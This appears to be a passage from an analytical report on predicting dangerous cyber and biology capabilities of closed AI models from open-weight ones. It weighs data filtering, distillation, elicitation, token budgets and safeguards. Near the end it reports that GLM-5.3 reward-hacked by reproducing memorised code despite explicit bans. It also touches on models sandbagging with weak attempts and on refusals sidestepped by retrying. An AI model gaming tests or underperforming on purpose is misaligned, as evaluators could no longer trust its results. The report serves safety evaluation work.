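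The comparison shows no clear offset between an open-weight model and a closed one of similar general capability, with refusals removed from both in the same way. This supports transfer, but it covers only one pair of models from a single developer, which probably trained them in similar ways. One of the general benchmarks, GPQA, also includes biology questions, so matching the models on it could hide part of a difference in biology.

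The most likely reason for the different results is how strictly the data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, whereas a model trained on half as much biology is still trained on a lot of it. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss more strictly for hazardous material, but it reused a filter built for the older GPT-4o. If o4-mini's training data also went through that filter, the comparison measures only the effect of halving the biology data. Wallace and colleagues think that training gpt-oss on the documents that were filtered out might make it more capable.

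The kind of test probably also matters. WMDP mostly tests recall of facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' models answered without working through the problem first. gpt-oss and o4-mini are reasoning models, and several of OpenAI's biology tests are about troubleshooting lab work, where a model can work out some of the answers from general biology.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. gpt-oss is far larger than the models in the filtering experiments, and going by Rathi and Radford's results, its size should have made the gap bigger. But large models might be better at inferring missing information from related material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless training data.

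Evaluators could add a term to the regression for models trained on filtered data, but they rarely know what value to enter. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or whether the filter worked.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because so much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot provided a rare test of this at close to frontier scale when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

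Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during post-training, the stages after the initial training on general text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security content in the data for an intermediate stage and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It succeeds if it runs code of its choice within three attempts.

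| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% | 2.25 |

Removing the data lowered the score by 0.80 in log-odds, which more than halves the odds of success. The released model still scored 2.14 higher than K3. Without the removal, the gain would have been 2.95, so Moonshot reduced the gain by about 27%. Measured in percentage points, the reduction is 17%, because the same change in log-odds is a smaller change in percentage points near the top of the scale.

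A reduction of 0.80 is large for calibration, though small compared with the progress between versions. In the earlier example, the developer of a closed model reported 30% where the line predicted 48%, a difference of 0.78. Removing data on Moonshot's scale would account for that whole difference, even if elicitation were perfect.

The size of the reduction is very uncertain, however. The three scores, and the 85.7% that Moonshot gives for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 19 and 18), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The ten-task difference between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much less likely to be chance.

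The comparison also assumes that the two versions of K3.1 Pro have about the same general capability. This is plausible because Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, but a small loss of general capability could explain part of the lower score.

Fine-tuning may restore more of the lost ability here than it did in the biology experiments. Moonshot removed tasks in the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro may still have learned a lot about security from the general text used earlier. Specialist training on exploits would also put back the kind of task that Moonshot removed. The model might therefore fall below a line fitted before specialist training but close to one fitted after it.

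### The distillation hypothesis

A model can also lack dangerous skills even if no one decided to remove them. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many general benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But on ExploitBench, it scored less than half as much as the leading American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a possible explanation. On this hypothesis, Moonshot trained K3 on many of Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the answers would have contained few examples of exploit development. K3 would then have learned much of Claude's general skill but little of its skill at writing exploits.

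The first step rests on an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, as Forkast reports. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had earlier given a different account of how the company keeps up. Before K3 was released, Zhang said that a lack of computing power had forced Moonshot to focus on fundamental research and efficiency, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Zhang was not replying to Kratsios.

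Some controlled evidence shows that a skill can get lost in this way. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's Korean or its arithmetic, then trained a new model from random weights to imitate it. Rathi and Radford cite this work as showing that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. But these students learned only from their teacher, whereas K3 would also have learned from ordinary text and code, including material on security. Distillation is therefore unlikely to have left K3 ignorant of hacking. More plausibly, it raised K3's general capability faster than its hacking ability.

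For calibration, that would have the same effect as an inflated index. Suppose distillation had added three index points to each of the two strongest open-weight models in the worked example, without improving their exploit scores. The fitted slope would drop from 0.174 to 0.129, and the prediction for the closed model at 158 would fall from 48% to 33%. This drop is bigger than in the earlier case of benchmark tuning, where all six models gained three points, because uneven distillation flattens the line. Developers also have the most reason to distil when they are trying to catch up with the frontier.

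### Other explanations for Kimi K3's cyber scores

Part of the gap comes from which models K3 was compared with. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the American models in the comparison as the most cyber-capable. Models chosen for their hacking ability will be ahead on a hacking test whatever K3's training data contained. To measure an offset, evaluators would have to compare K3 with closed models of the same general capability, including ones that are mediocre at hacking.

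The evaluations were also limited to two tests, ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company network, and NIST calls them preliminary. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are an unlikely cause, but ordinary under-elicitation is harder to rule out.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, is more favourable. It found K3 much more reliable in long cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models, although K3's vulnerability research did not produce a confirmed security impact. Irregular sees open-weight models as quickly following the path that closed models took. If that is right, K3's hacking ability may simply be at an earlier stage, and no special explanation is needed. But K3 still lowers the fitted line if its hacking ability lags further behind closed models than its general capability does.

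K3 may also have had too little security training of its own. In Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro, exploit ability rose steadily with more post-training, and the version with security data reached 90.5% on the in-house test, which supports this explanation. Moonshot overcame much of K3's weakness within months, whatever the cause. AISI also suspects developers behind the frontier of tuning for popular benchmarks, which could produce high general scores and weaker hacking without any distillation.

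More than one of these explanations could be true, and K3's scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Evaluators could test the distillation hypothesis using biology scores. Closed models' safeguards also block dangerous biology, so a model distilled from them should do worse than its general capability implies on hazardous virology but not on ordinary biology. A shortage of security training would affect only the cyber scores.

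A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on answers from a closed model with its safeguards running, and another copy on answers from a helpful-only version of the closed model. If the copies matched on general benchmarks but differed on exploit tests, the experiment would show that training on safeguarded answers can cause such a difference, though it would not prove that Moonshot had trained its model this way.

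### The direction of the errors

Whether the prediction for a closed model comes out too low or too high depends on which models the training data affected.

| What happened in training | Effect on the comparison | Prediction for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the open-weight models had dangerous data removed | the fitted line is too low | too low |
| Only the strongest open-weight models had it removed | the line is also too flat | too low, increasingly so at the frontier |
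| Open-weight models gained general skill by distillation | their index is too high for their dangerous skills | too low |
| Only the closed model had dangerous data removed | the closed model falls below a sound line | too high |
| Both groups had it removed equally thoroughly | the effects partly cancel | about right, or too high if filtering affects stronger models more |

Most of the known and suspected effects of filtering and distillation on open-weight models would make cyber predictions too low. Moonshot removed security data from the training set of one of the strongest open-weight models, and distillation, if it happened on a large scale, would add to the error. An evaluator should therefore be slow to accept a developer's low cyber score just because it matches the prediction.

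The comparison is less clear in biology. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety, and OpenAI also filtered its open-weight model. Without knowing how thorough each filter was, an evaluator can't tell which group lost more.

A false accusation is most likely when the closed model was trained on filtered data and the calibration models were not. If filtering lowered the closed model at 158 by 0.84, the effect of O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, its true score would be about 29%, but the line predicts 48%. A developer that tested the model perfectly and reported 29% would still appear to have hidden something.

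Brief fine-tuning could help tell the two situations apart, if the developer allows it. Hidden abilities often come back after a few training steps, whereas filtered knowledge stayed partly missing after thousands. A score that barely rises would support the developer's explanation, although a poor scaffold could also keep it low. The developer could provide better evidence with a comparison like Moonshot's, reporting the same model's scores with and without the removed data on a test that outsiders can run on their own models.

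## Open and closed models measured side by side

Filtering and distillation can make a model's dangerous skills differ from the level expected from its general capability, so only direct measurement shows the gap between open-weight and closed models. Government institutes, security companies and one rival developer have run both kinds of model on the same hacking tests. A regression would need a matching general-capability score for every model, which they seldom publish. They usually publish a lag instead, which is the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

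### From a lag to an offset

Take an open-weight model that comes out in December. In general capability it matches a closed model from August, so it is four months behind. On hacking tests it only matches a closed model from June, so there it is six months behind. The August model then has the same general capability as the open-weight model, plus two more months of progress in hacking. A line fitted to open-weight models like this one would predict too low a hacking score for the August model. In the terms of the regression,

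offset = r × (cyber lag − general lag)

where r is the monthly rise in leading closed models' log-odds on the hacking test. If the two lags are equal, the offset is zero and the relation plausibly transfers. A longer cyber lag suggests that closed models score above the line, and a shorter one that they score below it.

Leading closed models gain nearly 1.2 index points a month. On the invented line from the worked example, each point adds 0.174 to the log-odds, so r, the monthly gain in log-odds, is about 0.21. If the cyber lag were two months longer than the general lag, the offset would be 0.42, which would raise the prediction for the closed model at 158 index points from 48% to 59%.

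This comparison assumes equal elicitation. Tools that suit closed models better would lengthen the cyber lag and look like an offset. The general and cyber lags should also describe the same open-weight model, or at least the same period, and use the same rule for deciding when one model matches another. A general lag averaged over the spring and a cyber lag for an August model could differ just because the gap changed over the summer.

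The formula also works only if progress is steady. When the frontier moves in jumps, months are a poor measure of the capability gap. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks apart, in November 2025 and February 2026. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, they are 5.4 index points apart, nearly twice what the usual pace would give. If an open-weight model matches Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6, the extra ten weeks of lag therefore understate how much further behind it is in capability.

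### Four months in general, six or seven in cyber

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, from January to late May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, or about seven points. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August.

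At face value, the cyber lag is two to three months longer, which implies an offset of 0.42 to 0.63 and a prediction of 59 to 64% for the closed model at 158.

The two lags are hard to compare directly, though, because the four-month average for the general lag presumably comes from a more lenient way of matching models. Epoch describes the cyber lag as the time since the closed frontier stood at GLM-5.3's level. By that rule, the general lag was at least five months for Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, five months after Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. It was at least nearly six months for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 with 148.2, after GPT-5 had reached 150. That leaves a difference of at most two months between the general and cyber lags, and possibly none. The general gap of eight points also suggests a lag closer to the cyber lag than to four months,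 since closed models gain nearly 1.2 points a month and need almost seven months to gain eight.

Open models' general scores may be inflated. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the ECI has even part of this bias, the true general lag could be as long as the cyber lag. Private benchmarks could have the opposite error, according to the same analysis, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through hosting companies, and a faulty setup there would make the models look worse than they are.

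An evaluator who has only the public index needs the correction whatever causes the offset, since closed models would still land above the line. But the cause affects how long the correction stays valid. If the offset comes from inflated general scores, it will shrink as soon as open-weight developers stop tuning for public benchmarks or the index starts to rely on private ones.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months on a harmless Epoch test, which involves reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. Developers don't filter furniture out of training data or train models to refuse questions about it. A cyber lag of six or seven months may therefore just reflect how far behind open-weight models are on tests their developers haven't aimed at, rather than the danger of the subject.

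### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK institute, AISI, tests two kinds of cyber ability separately. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with more than ten years in the field.

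GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The institute also ran the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release.

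AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The distinction matters for calibration because only poor planning would also lower a model's scores on ordinary agentic benchmarks. A general index that gave those benchmarks more weight might therefore predict stalls caused by poor planning.

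*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended research on real targets.

The gap was wider a year earlier. The UK institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 showed a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months, while Epoch's general lag was about three months. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes CAISI's 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. The 2025 evidence therefore points to a sizeable offset, at least against Epoch's index. On short tasks, most of that offset seems to have disappeared by mid-2026, so a correction estimated from 2025 models would now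 be too large.

### How much the budget matters

Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure cyber ability as a time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. The time horizon has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

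The token budget had a larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the current pace. An evaluator who gave one group of models five times the budget of the other could erase the measured lag or nearly triple it, depending on which group got more.

Equal budgets solve only part of the problem, because models differ in how well they use extra resources. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a timed test of exploit development, which has 869 tasks according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The gap in log-odds therefore grew from 0.65 at two hours to 0.81 at six.

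Evaluators can give models equal time, tokens or money, and the choice can favour some models over others. Z.ai converted its time limits to tokens using each model's usual speed, which it put at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so two hours gave GLM-5.3 almost three times as many tokens as K3. Equal spending would favour open-weight models even more. AISI estimated that a full run on the network range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could buy roughly seven billion tokens from V4 Pro.

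Money is probably the right measure for someone worried about attackers. To check a developer's score, evaluators should match the developer's token budget, if they know it. The choice between money and tokens matters less on short tasks. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

### When the cyber lag is the shorter one

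CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closest to what the formula requires, because one institute placed one model on both a general and a cyber scale. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level on cyber with Opus 4.6, released just over four months earlier. This time the cyber lag is about two months shorter than the general lag. The formula gives an offset of −0.42, which would lower the prediction for the closed model at 158 from 48% to 38%. Epoch's lags had raised it to about 60%.

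A two-month difference is weak evidence. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are only 1.6 points apart on the ECI, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. They also come from different developers, so GLM-5.2 may look good at hacking partly because CAISI matched it with an OpenAI model on one scale and an Anthropic model on the other. Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 on the cyber scale would settle the question.

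DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the same pattern, though the figures come from two institutes. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the overall lag, and the UK institute measured the cyber lags.

| Open-weight model | Overall lag (CAISI) | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Network range (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months | more than 7 months |
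| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months | nearly 7 months |

Both models are closer to the frontier on short hacking tasks than overall. On the range, GLM-5.2 is slightly further behind than it is overall, while V4 Pro could be closer or further behind. The sign of the offset therefore seems to depend on the length of the attack as well as the model, so evaluators should fit short tasks and long attacks separately.

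CAISI finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones overall than Epoch's average of four months, and private tests may be part of the reason. CAISI's overall scale includes PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Open-weight models look weaker overall on a general scale that is harder to tune for, which makes their hacking look stronger relative to their overall ability.

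The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models depends a lot on which scores count as "general". The last two columns give the difference in log-odds between GLM-5.2 and each closed model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gap to Opus 4.8 | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 0.37 | 1.31 |
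| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 0.77 | 1.60 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | −0.06 | 0.69 |

GLM-5.2 trails closed models by about as much in hacking as in software engineering, and mostly by less in science. Closed models would therefore seem to have a special advantage in hacking when compared using an index made mainly of science questions, but that advantage largely disappears when the comparison uses coding. This is another reason to use a coding score as a second predictor, preferably from a private benchmark. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark is only about a fifth of the gap on the private one, although the two benchmarks agree on the gap with Opus 4.8.

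DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 rank differently on the two tests, which is ordinary variation between open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores slightly higher on PortBench, at 43.8%, but CAISI's estimate for it on the hacking challenges is about 0.3 lower in log-odds.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which was close to the leading closed models on many general benchmarks, is the best case for an offset in favour of closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24% in the same assessment, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

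The size of the gap depends heavily on scoring. K3's 32% includes credit for partial progress. The leading models scored more than twice that, so the gap on this measure was at least 1.3 in log-odds. If only full exploits count, K3's score is zero and the gap has no upper limit. Zero successes in 41 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and even that rate would put K3 about 2.5 behind in log-odds. A regression on partial credit would therefore give a very different offset from one on full exploits, even for the same model and tasks.

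K3's place on the joint cyber scale is also based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' estimates draw on several types of hacking task, so the two institutes give K3 a wider interval. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and published the first results in July, before the weights' scheduled release. If exploit development is K3's weakest skill, the scale understates its overall hacking ability. The range result suggests that K3 really was well behind, but one range isn't enough to determine by how many months.

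### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has had more outside testing than any of the other models, and the testers disagree. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A month later, Epoch estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months.

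Four months before August is April 2026, and six or seven months before is January or February. The largest recent advance in AI hacking, by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came between those dates. An open-weight model has therefore caught up with that advance if the four-month estimate is right, but not if the longer one is, which makes the difference between the estimates more important than two or three months would suggest.

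Anthropic's test results are more consistent with CAISI's estimate. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The difference is only 0.18 in log-odds. Abdullahi (2026) identifies the Mythos model as Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

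Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues in its post that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards put strong hacking tools in the hands of criminals, an argument that a high score for GLM-5.3 strengthens. But the result also reflects poorly on Anthropic's lead, because it means a free model had nearly caught up with the one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. ExploitBench scores from other testers also support the result. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, and most testers put GLM-5.3 near that.

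| Who tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, at first | one attempt per task | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, after changing its setup | one attempt per task | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | run in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software | 54.4% |
| CAISI | best of three attempts | about 61% |

The Japanese result is an example of failed elicitation. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored well below the older GLM-5.2. IPA's AI safety institute checked the records and found that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for any exploits it may have written in them.

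The institute then changed three settings, which controlled whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, whether that reasoning stayed in the context, and whether the software explicitly switched reasoning on. Calls to the grading tool went from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3's score rose by 3.3 in log-odds. The same changes raised the score of GLM-5.2, its predecessor from the same developer, by only 0.2. On the invented line, an error of 3.3 corresponds to 19 index points, several times any offset that the lag comparisons suggest.

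After the fix, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced of the benchmark's five levels in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. But the institute reran only the two GLM models. It scored Opus 4.8 at 32.6%, lower than the 38.1% that CAISI measured, so part of GLM-5.3's lead over Opus may come from the setup.

Z.ai's own figures show that how a model compares with another can vary between cyber tests. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, a gap of 1.1 in log-odds. Epoch's cyber index combines many such tests, which may be one reason its estimate of the lag differs from CAISI's.

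### Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 cheated

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks from its CyScenarioBench. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show the same progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

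In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, since a model that remembers the original file can spot what has changed. No rule forbade this. Irregular then ran tests that explicitly banned reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets the expected result without doing the task as intended.

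This finding doesn't affect the three completed attacks, but it casts doubt on scores from tests built on public code. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, and if every model had memorised equally much, the problem wouldn't matter for calibration. That is unlikely in lag comparisons, which always match a newer open-weight model with an older closed one. The newer model's training data can include more of the published fixes, analyses and exploits for known flaws. Japan's institute gives a similar warning about ExploitBench, which uses only publicly known flaws. Memorisation could therefore make the cyber lag look shorter than it is, and may explain part of GLM-5.3's apparent equality with Mythos Preview.

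### What the evaluators left out

None of the lag estimates from UK AISI or CAISI uses strong elicitation. AISI did not try to adapt its setup to particular models. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, though it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and could have modified it.

Testing the open models without first removing their refusals probably lowered their agentic hacking scores very little. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each, although it refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the UK institute's tasks, but retrying a few times got around this.

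The larger omission is that CAISI didn't fine-tune GLM-5.2 or give it tailored tools. It ran a standard agent with a limit of one million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive and 300 messages on ExploitBench. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. These checks would catch a gross error in serving the model, but they wouldn't show how much better it could hack with tools built for it.

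Two independent comparisons suggest that better tools would help open-weight models considerably. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder targets, though GLM-5.1 matched it throughout, and that a good harness, or scaffold, closed most of the gap. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models had to rediscover and exploit ten flaws that the testers had found, including one that let attackers take over accounts at a large American bank. The testers ran it with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens, and GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6.

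In Epoch's May data, GLM-5.1 had an ECI of 149.9 and Opus 4.6 had 155.3. So on this test an open-weight model beat a closed one whose general capability score was more than five points higher, the opposite of what happened with Kimi K3. This is only one test, with ten scenarios, but public benchmarks could not have prepared the models for it. The result also counts against the simple version of the distillation hypothesis, because GLM-5.1, like K3, is alleged to have learned from a Claude model.

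Test budgets are also small compared with what a serious attacker might spend. Japan's institute estimated that GLM-5.3 cost about $17 per task on ExploitBench. In a late-October report, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

More elicitation for open-weight models would probably shorten the measured cyber lag. The true lag may not be shorter than the measured one, though, because nobody fully elicited the closed models either. A useful experiment would spend the same number of working days on tools and prompts for an open and a closed model that CAISI has already placed on its scales, such as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 as well would show how much capability a comparison without training misses.

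### Biology

Almost all of this evidence concerns hacking, and hardly anything comparable exists for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The estimate of "a few months" covers both domains together and is too vague to compare with the general lag of open models behind closed ones.

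CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several American models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them and in more detail. But the test measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, not whether their answers were correct, so the results don't show whether their abilities differ.

The most informative biology comparison is still OpenAI's, between gpt-oss and the helpful-only version of o3. In Epoch AI's May data, gpt-oss has an ECI of 140.8 and o3 has 147.3. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, but not on most of OpenAI's own. If the ECI values are right, an open-weight model did nearly as well in biology as a closed model 6.5 points ahead of it. That would put closed models below the line in biology, but the result may only reflect the specialist training and browser that gpt-oss was given. The ECI values are too uncertain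 to support a much stronger conclusion, since the interval for gpt-oss runs from 135.3 to 148.0.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index could measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, for comparison with the general lag, but only if refusals no longer distort the scores. Removing that distortion for closed models requires the developer's help.

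## Which version of a closed model the fit predicts

The fitted line predicts what a closed model would score without refusals or filters. Outsiders can seldom test that version, and a developer's published score may come from a different one.

### Four versions of one model

A deployed closed model has all its safeguards running. The developer can switch off the system-level safeguards but keep the trained refusals, make a helpful-only version, or fine-tune that version on exploits or virology.

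The table shows the score each version should get if the relation transfers and every model gets equally good tools and budgets. The prediction comes from the line fitted before specialist training.

| Version | Who can test it | Score compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | anyone with an account | lower, often by a lot |
| System-level safeguards off | government institutes, invited testers, some vetted customers | slightly lower if refusals are rare, much lower if they are common |
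| Helpful-only | the developer and testers it invites | about equal |
| Fine-tuned for the domain | the developer, or outsiders on its terms | higher |

A score from a closed model with specialist training belongs with the line fitted after specialist training.

If refusals fall on tasks at random, a model that refuses a share q of the tasks scores (1 − q) times what it could have scored. Suppose the closed model at 158 in the worked example can solve 48% of the exploit tasks. Refusing 0.7% of them would lower its score only to 47.7%. Refusing a quarter would lower it to 36%, as much as a shortfall of 0.5 in log-odds, and refusing 90% would lower it to about 5%.

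Models rarely refuse tasks at random, but if a tester publishes the refusal rate, readers can put bounds on what the model would have scored without refusals. In the earlier example, the developer reported 30%, below the prediction interval of 38–59%. If the model refused 10% of the tasks, its ability lies between 30% and 40%, depending on how many of those tasks it would have solved. If it refused 20%, the upper bound is 50%, and refusals alone could explain the whole gap. These bounds don't hold if the model deliberately makes weak attempts instead of refusing openly.

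### Why as-deployed scores shift

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work. Fable's cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

This is a problem for the prediction as well as the reported score. Calibration depends on ordinary benchmarks rarely triggering safeguards. If safeguards lowered the index by one point, the prediction would fall from 48% to 44%. A single benchmark has little effect on an index built from dozens, but the same safeguards could interfere with other coding benchmarks.

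According to paddo, the predecessor, Fable 5, had a classifier that routed its hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch would have recorded a mix of the two models' scores as Fable 5's.

Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept those on virology and toxicology. A general biology score from July might therefore differ from one in September even though the weights were the same. The result can also depend on who runs the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who spends a week requesting exploits could plausibly be flagged.

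### What institutes and developers have tested

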